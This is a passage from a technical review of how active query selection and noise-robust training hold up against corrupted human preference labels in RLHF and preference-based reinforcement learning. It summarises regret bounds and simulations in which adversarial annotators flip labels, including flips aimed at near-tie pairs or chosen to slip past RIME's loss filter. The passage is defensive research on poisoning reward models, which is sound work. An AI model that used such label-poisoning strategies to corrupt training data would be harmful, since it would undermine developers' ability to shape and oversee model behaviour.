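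### Choosing the number of flips to tolerate

The recommended threshold, √d/C, depends on C, the number of labels a malicious annotator will flip. Since nobody knows this number, Di and colleagues replace C with a tolerance C̄ chosen in advance. If C is at most C̄, the regret is of order d√T + dC̄. If C is higher, regret is only guaranteed to grow no faster than the number of rounds, which is true of any algorithm.

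The guarantee no longer holds once the number of flipped labels exceeds the tolerance C̄, but the estimate degrades gradually. If C̄ is 25, a 26th flip adds at most another α to the estimation error.

A higher tolerance requires more labels before comparisons get full weight. If every v has length 1, reaching the necessary precision takes about C̄²/d unweighted labels per direction, or C̄² labels over d perpendicular directions. When the labels are weighted, it can take up to 2C̄². A tolerance of 25 flips therefore requires 625 labels without weights and up to 1,250 with them, both more than the employer's 500. To cover an annotator who might flip all 50 of her answers, the employer could need up to 5,000 labels, the size of the passive dataset, before every comparison counts fully.

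At a tolerance of √T, the term dC̄ equals d√T, so protection against that many flips does not change the order of the regret. He et al. prove that this is the limit for algorithms with near-optimal regret on clean data, since any such algorithm must have regret proportional to T against some adversaries with about √T flips. Intuitively, a learner with low regret rarely tries options that look bad. If it tries an option only about √T times, an adversary with that many flips can falsify every trial and hide that the option is the best one. An algorithm that accepts more regret on clean data, for example of order T^0.75, may withstand more flips. The running example has 25 flips, slightly more than the square root of 500, which is about 22.

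Some methods adapt to an unknown C, but they work only against a weak adversary, not against an annotator who sees the pair she is labelling.

A fixed tolerance also suits some attackers better than others. If a malicious annotator flips a constant share of all labels, C and the term dC both grow in proportion to T. More labels then do not lower the average regret per round below a constant, just as they did not remove the bias of robust DPO under a fixed share of adversarial flips.

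### Simulations with four kinds of attack

Di and colleagues tested RCDB on a simulated problem with 5 features, 32 possible responses and 2,000 rounds. The adversary could flip 45 labels, the square root of 2,000 rounded up. They compared four attacks, averaging each over ten runs:

- The greedy attack flips the first 45 labels.
- The random attack flips each label with a fixed probability until the budget runs out.
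- The adversarial attack flips a label only if it agrees with the more likely answer, so it wastes no flips on labels that chance has already made misleading.
- The misleading attack makes one inferior response win all its comparisons.

RCDB had lower regret than three existing algorithms under the greedy and random attacks, and it remained robust under the other two attacks. The most informative comparison is with MaxPairUCB, which selects pairs by the same kind of rule but fits an unweighted model. When the greedy attack's budget rose from 20 to 200 flips, RCDB's regret increased roughly linearly, as the theory predicts. RCDB benefited from knowing the exact number of flips, but Di and colleagues also tuned the other algorithms separately for each attack.

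*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) adapts the weights to an agent that takes a sequence of actions and is trained to avoid rare bad outcomes. Its method, WSP-CVaR-RLHF, maximizes the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction q of outcomes. In each episode, an annotator compares what the agent did with one fixed reference sequence. The learner computes the weight after observing the agent's actions but before the annotator labels the comparison, and it cannot query the same episode twice.

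The regret bound over T episodes, again omitting γ and smaller terms, is of order

d√(T/q) + dC/q

Using CVaR to focus on the worst fifth of outcomes (q = 0.2) multiplies the ordinary learning term by 2.2 and the flip term by 5. The flip term grows more because the errors caused by flipped labels can all fall on the bad outcomes, which CVaR weights up to 1/q times as heavily as an ordinary average does.

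In their simulation, the agent chose among nine controllers with four possible final outcomes, and the reward had two features. The adversary flipped 20 labels in 6,000 episodes, using versions of the same four attacks. The table gives the range of mean total regret across the attacks, with ten trials for each.

| Method | Outcome probabilities known | Outcome probabilities learned |
|---|---|---|
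| Uncertainty weights | 2,603–2,700 | 3,559–3,630 |
| No weights, wider confidence region | 5,367–5,505 | 5,943–6,026 |

When the agent knew the outcome probabilities, weighting roughly halved the regret and lowered it in every trial. But the unweighted method had to allow for flips by widening its confidence region everywhere, which made it explore far more. Ni and Lai also ran a third method that used no weights and made no allowance for flips. In some conditions, it had lower regret than the weighted method, even though the adversary was flipping labels.

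But that third method had lost its guarantee. With known outcome probabilities, its confidence region contained the true parameters for the whole run in only 80% of trials with 60 flips, and in none with 80. The regions of both robust methods did so in every trial. The results show that weights greatly reduce how much a valid guarantee worsens a learner's decisions. They are weaker evidence that weights improve the decisions of a learner that needs no guarantee, at least when only a small share of the labels is false.

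### Clear pairs and many features

The regret bounds divide both the √T term and the flip term by γ. With reward differences of up to 4, as in Di and colleagues' simulation, γ is 0.018, which makes both terms 57 times larger. For the logistic function, a refined version of RCDB removes γ from the √T term by estimating the actual curvature of each comparison. γ remains in the flip term because the adversary can concentrate flips on clear pairs, where each flip moves the parameters further.

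The number of features is a greater obstacle. With the 384 features that Yang and colleagues use, 25 flips and 500 rounds, dC is 9,600 and d√T is about 8,600. Both are far larger than 500, so the guarantee is vacuous even before constants and logarithms are included. The term d√T alone stays above T until about 147,000 rounds. Such bounds are pessimistic, and the limit of α per flip holds at any sample size. But with barely more than one label per feature, almost every comparison is highly uncertain, so the weights shrink nearly all of them.

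### From linear features to neural networks

RCDB assumes that the reward is linear in known features. He et al. point out that small departures from linearity can count as corruption. If the model's prediction is off by at most ε in each of T rounds, the total corruption is at most εT. By the same reasoning, a linear preference model whose predicted probability is off by 5 percentage points for every answer would use up a budget of 25 flips over 500 labels, even if no one flips a label on purpose.

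Ye, Xiong, Gu and Zhang extended the weights to nonlinear contextual bandits. Without feature vectors, a learner can measure uncertainty by finding the two candidate models whose predictions differ most on the new comparison, relative to how much they differ on the weighted data so far. If the models are linear, the largest such ratio is exactly √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). For a large neural network, finding this pair of models is hard. The ratio may also be uninformative, because a network that can memorize its training data can usually fit all the earlier labels and still predict either label for a new comparison. Nearly every comparison would then get a low weight.

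A simpler option is to freeze a language model and fit a linear reward on top of it, as Zhao and Jun do. The features then stay fixed, so the learner can compute Σ, and the proof applies as long as the true reward is close to linear in the features. If training also changes the language model, the feature differences change too, and the proof fails at the step that relies on Σ never shrinking. A comparison that looked well covered when its label arrived, and so got full weight, may later turn out to have few others like it. Recomputing all the weights after each round of training would partly fix this, but the new weights would depend on the labels that had shaped the features.

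Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, note that reward models usually give a single score with no estimate of how reliable it is. Their method adds calibrated uncertainty estimates and uses them to reweight the training signal when the language model learns from the reward model. This can stop the language model from exploiting unreliable scores, but the weights are applied only after the labels have shaped the reward model, so a false label with high leverage has already had its full effect on the scores.

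Ensembles and dropout, which some active learners already use to select queries, could supply weights before the label arrives. But networks trained on the same few labels can agree and all be wrong, and a high-leverage comparison would then get full weight. Di and colleagues leave robust algorithms for neural networks to future work.

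## Experiments that combine active selection with noise-robust training in neural networks

For most neural networks, the evidence has to come from experiments, most of them in preference-based reinforcement learning. Annotators compare short clips of an agent playing a game or controlling a simulated robot, a reward model learns from their answers, and the agent trains to maximize the predicted reward. The reward model usually follows Bradley-Terry, so a label's loss depends on the margin the same way as in DPO. Researchers often replace the annotators with a program that knows the true reward, which lets them flip a known share of the labels.

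### Ensemble disagreement and an assumed 10% of random answers

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained an ensemble of reward networks and requested labels for the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions varied most. They assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Half of all random answers are correct, so this is the mixture likelihood with an error rate of 5%. The slope of the resulting loss is 0.24 at a margin of −4, compared with 0.98 for the ordinary loss, and 0.45 at a tie, compared with 0.50. A false label on a close pair therefore keeps about nine tenths of the gradient it would have under the ordinary loss.

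One experiment replaced the selection rule with random queries, using 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. In some tasks, choosing queries by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random. The labels came from a program that never made mistakes, and every run kept the 10% assumption, so the experiment isolates the effect of selection on clean labels. It does not show whether the assumption helped, or whether wrong labels do more damage when the learner picks the queries.

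The runs with human annotators contained real errors, but Christiano and colleagues could not isolate the effect of those errors. On most of the games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. This may be due to annotators' mistakes, disagreement between them, or the uneven pace at which they worked.

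### Simulated annotators who make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark with several kinds of simulated annotator, including one that flips 10% of its answers at random. They tested a version of Christiano and colleagues' method and a newer algorithm, PEBBLE, both with disagreement sampling. Both algorithms often performed poorly when annotators could give wrong answers.

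Lee and colleagues also compared six selection rules for PEBBLE on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot. Selecting pairs by disagreement between networks or by the entropy of a single network's prediction worked best, while choosing pairs to cover the range of behaviours did no better than random selection. They draw one overall ranking from this comparison and don't discuss whether labelling mistakes change it. When the annotator could declare a tie, the two uncertainty-based rules received more ties than the others but still produced better agents. Near ties are therefore common among queries selected with neural networks too, and losses that discount surprising labels give the least protection on such queries.

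In a separate experiment on Walker, a two-legged robot, with 500 labels and 10% random flips, label smoothing gave marginal gains. Lee and colleagues present this as Christiano and colleagues' method, but they apply the 10% to the label instead of the prediction, which gives label smoothing with an error rate of 5%. The smoothed loss has a slope of 0.93 at a margin of −4, so the result is weak evidence about Christiano and colleagues' loss. Lee and colleagues also tested the losses and the selection rules on different robots, so their experiments cannot show how the two interact.

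### Filtering and reversing suspect labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) added a filter to PEBBLE. The filter scores each label by its ordinary loss, −log σ(m). It keeps labels that score below a threshold, reverses those that score above 6.9, to which the model gives less than a 0.1% chance, and drops the rest. The threshold starts high and falls during training, and it ended at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press, a robot-arm task. If the model rates the two options in a pair exactly equal, the label scores 0.69, so both of these thresholds admit it whether or not it is correct.

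Another experiment compared RIME with other robust methods when 30% of the labels were flipped at random. All the methods used the same selection rule, disagreement sampling, so only the training method varied. The first two columns give the average true reward per episode, and the last two give the success rate.

| Training method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
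| PEBBLE, ordinary loss | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| Truncated logistic loss, redescending | 548 | 234 | 36.0% | 20.2% |
| Mean absolute error, symmetric | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| Trimming by loss | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Label smoothing made little difference, as expected from its small effect on the slope. The methods that discount or remove surprising labels did better, so they can help against random flips even when the learner chooses its queries. However, the results varied widely between runs, and RIME's small lead over trimming on Quadruped is little evidence that it is the better method.

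RIME's advantage also depended on having many labels. At this error rate, the main experiments used from 1,000 labels on Walker to 80,000 on Hammer. With 500 labels on Walker, RIME still outscored PEBBLE by 493 to 230. But with 2,000 labels on Quadruped, it scored 117 to PEBBLE's 125, and with 20,000 on Hammer, it succeeded 1.8% of the time, compared with 15.7% for PEBBLE. A developer who uses active selection to collect fewer labels may therefore lose the benefit of the filter.

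Five students without robotics training each gave 100 labels to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet RIME learned the task and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Some of those contradictions may have been differences of opinion rather than mistakes. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) used human labels to compare selection rules on a maze task. With labels pooled from six people, ensemble disagreement scored 122.6 and random selection scored 122.5, while three other active rules scored between 104 and 107.

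### Flips aimed at close pairs and at the filter

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) come closest to an adversarial test in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They kept RIME's general set-up but changed which labels were wrong. They flipped one set of labels on the pairs that the reward model rated closest to a tie, and another on the pairs where the model rated the false label most plausible, so that the filter would accept it. Each cell gives the average final reward over five runs with 10% and with 30% of labels flipped.

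| Task | Random flips | Flips on near ties | Flips chosen to pass the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 848 / 363 | 918 / 498 | 898 / 550 |
| HalfCheetah | 652 / 473 | 550 / 182 | 565 / 408 |
| Quadruped | 575 / 313 | 460 / 195 | 508 / 85 |
| Sweep Into | 3,467 / 1,718 | 2,399 / 1,618 | 1,416 / 87 |
| Hammer | 4,058 / 2,391 | 2,568 / 860 | 2,231 / 814 |
| Button Press | 3,806 / 2,782 | 3,215 / 865 | 3,069 / 714 |

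Across the six tasks and four error rates, from 10% to 40%, flips on near ties did more damage than random flips in 19 of 24 cases, as did flips chosen to pass the filter. Walker was the main exception, and Li and colleagues found no clear reason for it.

Flips on near ties resemble what a malicious annotator could do if uncertainty sampling chose her questions. To choose flips that pass the filter, an attacker needs to know more, both the true answer and the model's prediction. Neither kind of flip steers the agent toward a particular goal, so an attacker who had one might do more damage with the same number of flips.

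Li and colleagues also ran three algorithms with no defence against wrong labels. RIME failed to rank first among the four algorithms in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. These experiments varied the label flips and the training algorithm, but the main comparisons did not vary the selection rule.

Errors on close pairs were much less harmful when the pairs really were close. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, a small vision-language model mislabeled 46% of comparisons, mostly those between similar images. The agent still learned the task, but it failed completely when labels were flipped at random at the same rate. The harm shown in the table probably comes mainly from pairs that look close only because the reward model has not yet learned to tell them apart.

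### How a filter can make an early flip permanent

A filter that relies on the current model can discard the labels that would correct a false one. In the earlier example with a penalty and a single false label on politeness, the trained model gives the false answer a 60% chance. An honest answer to the same question has a loss of 0.91, which is above the final threshold of 0.71 on Button Press, so the filter drops it and every honest answer that follows. With the final threshold of 0.97 on Walker, the filter would keep the first honest answer. But if two false answers came first, the honest one would have a loss of 1.09 and the filter would drop it too.

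RIME rechecks all stored labels at each update, but this doesn't help in the example because the losses still come from a model fitted only to the false labels. If the model became confident enough in the wrong answer, the filter would even reverse the correct labels, and the model would then train on more false labels. RIME's lenient early threshold lowers this risk but also lets in more false labels at the start.

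Active selection can then prevent the learner from collecting more answers about politeness. Once the filter has removed the honest answers, the networks in the ensemble all fit the same false ones and tend to make similar predictions about politeness, so disagreement sampling selects other questions. Random selection would keep returning to politeness, but the new answers would affect training only if the filter kept them.

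In reinforcement learning, a wrong reward model can also lead the agent to stop producing the clips that would reveal the error. The same can happen when a language model generates the responses being compared. Collecting all the labels at the start would prevent the reward model from affecting which clips are labelled, but Christiano and colleagues found that this worked badly because the agent later behaved in ways that the early labels did not cover.

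Several of Cheng and colleagues' results fit this account. On Walker with 500 labels and 10% random flips, PEBBLE scored 749 without a filter and 688 with one. The filter helped only after they pretrained the reward model to predict how unfamiliar each state was, a task that needs no labels, which raised the score to 909. Filters with a fixed threshold could also be worse than none. At 30% flips, thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gave scores of 98, 179 and 256, compared with 431 for unfiltered PEBBLE. A threshold of 0.5 rejects every label on a tie, which leaves an untrained model with almost nothing to learn from.

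In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues raised the filter's threshold for pairs on which the ensemble disagreed, reasoning that the model's judgement is unreliable there. This did worse than their standard threshold, and they suspect that it admitted too many new labels after each round of queries. Disagreement sampling picks the pairs for which this threshold is most lenient, so a false label on a newly queried pair would usually pass the filter.

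More labels did not make up for a high error rate. By the earlier formula for random flips, 10,000 labels with 40% flips are equivalent to about 400 clean ones, and 500 labels with 10% flips are equivalent to 320. Yet on Walker, RIME scored 555 with the 10,000 labels and 909 with the 500. The gap could come from early filtering errors or from the network memorizing wrong labels. Since every run used disagreement sampling, the results don't show how much the selection rule contributed.

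Later methods try to give the learner a second source of evidence. In *TREND* (2025), three reward models select clean-looking labels for one another, and a few expert demonstrations provide evidence that false labels cannot change. With labels from a vision-language model, it raised the success rate on a drawer-opening task by more than 40%. The demonstrations are probably the more important safeguard against a deliberate attack, because three models trained on the same false labels can make the same mistake. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) combines entropy-based selection with a running estimate of each trainer's reliability. Its agents learned faster in most tasks, but the results are preliminary, and the trainers gave feedback on actions instead of making comparisons.

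### Selection and robust losses in language models

Research on language models has largely studied selection and robust losses separately. The advice on selection conflicts. Muldrew and colleagues favour pairs with a large predicted reward gap, whereas Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, found that pairs with small gaps generally worked better than pairs with large gaps or pairs chosen at random. Redescending losses help least on small-gap pairs. Yang, Cui and colleagues also recommend spending more of the labelling budget in early rounds. This provides more correct labels to counteract an early flipped one, but it also means that more labels arrive before the model can be used to detect errors in them.

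*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses newer models to test a selection rule inspired by Muldrew and colleagues' rule, with the same number of labels for active and random selection. As its title suggests, random selection is a strong baseline. If active selection saves few labels, an employer has little reason to accept a smaller dataset in which each label has more influence.

Human preference data already contain wrong labels, so experiments on active selection can include noise without adding it artificially. Zhao and Jun used the recorded answers in Anthropic's dialogues, with one fixed label for each pair, and averaged their results over 50 random splits of the data. Their ranking of selection rules holds under some natural error. But nobody knows which labels were wrong, and because the labels were fixed, the experiment could not test what happens when an annotator chooses her answer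 after seeing the query.

Tests of robust losses usually start from a complete dataset. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) compares losses after randomly flipping up to 40% of the labels. Its symmetric losses did better than DPO, label smoothing and robust DPO, even though robust DPO was given the true error rate. They also beat ROPO's loss at the highest flip rates on one dataset. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with flipped labels and gives every method the data in the same fixed order. The fixed order makes the comparison fair, but it removes the effect that matters under active selection, where a false answer can change which questions come next. The method also uses ordinary DPO for its first 7% of updates, so false labels seen during that time get full weight.

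Cheng and colleagues' experiments with robots suggest that a loss that discounts surprising labels should still help an active learner when flips are random and many correct labels bear on the same question. But multiplying the label savings from one study by the noise tolerance from another would overstate the combined benefit, because collecting fewer labels leaves fewer correct ones for identifying a false one. RIME lost its advantage on two tasks when labels were scarce.

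Zhao and Jun judge selection rules mainly by how accurately the model predicts preferences. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, however, DPO and label smoothing had the highest accuracy on clean test labels but the lowest win rates for the text they generated. A combination of active selection and noise-robust training that looks robust when judged by accuracy could therefore produce a worse chatbot.

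A direct test would combine two selection methods (random and active), two losses (ordinary and robust) and three kinds of label noise (none, random flips and adversarial flips), giving twelve conditions with the same number of labels in each. In the adversarial conditions, the attacker would have to answer each query as it arrived, because an attacker who chose the flips in advance could not account for how each answer affects later queries.
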